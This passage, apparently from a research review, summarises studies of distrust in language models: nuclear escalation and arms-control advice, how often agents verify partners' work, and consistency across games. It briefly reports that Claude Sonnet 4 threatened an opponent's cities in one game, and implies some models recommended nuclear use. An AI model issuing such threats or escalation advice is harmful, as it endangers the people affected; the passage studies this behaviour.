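Distrust does not appear to be a single trait, even within nuclear policy. Jensen and colleagues found that the models most guarded on one issue were not consistently the most guarded on others. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the most similar advice about escalation but very different advice about arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

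Advising against cooperation doesn't necessarily show distrust either. When the researchers repeated a few arms control prompts and let the models reject the listed options, the models rejected them in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A model forced to choose between yes and no may look hostile when it would otherwise propose a reciprocal deal.

General caution can also hide changes in trust. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) counted how often models paid to verify a partner's work and found that the rate varied enormously between models with no history with the partner. Chen treats this initial rate as a trait of the model and measures trust by how far checking falls as a partner proves reliable. A model that checks everything at first may still learn to trust quickly, while infrequent checking may reflect carelessness rather than trust.

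The evidence fits several separate habits better than a general tendency to distrust. None of these studies tested the same models in small games, crises and joint work while recording what they expected of the other side, so a weak common tendency remains possible. It would have to be weak because Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated with strangers in one game and threatened the other side's cities in another.
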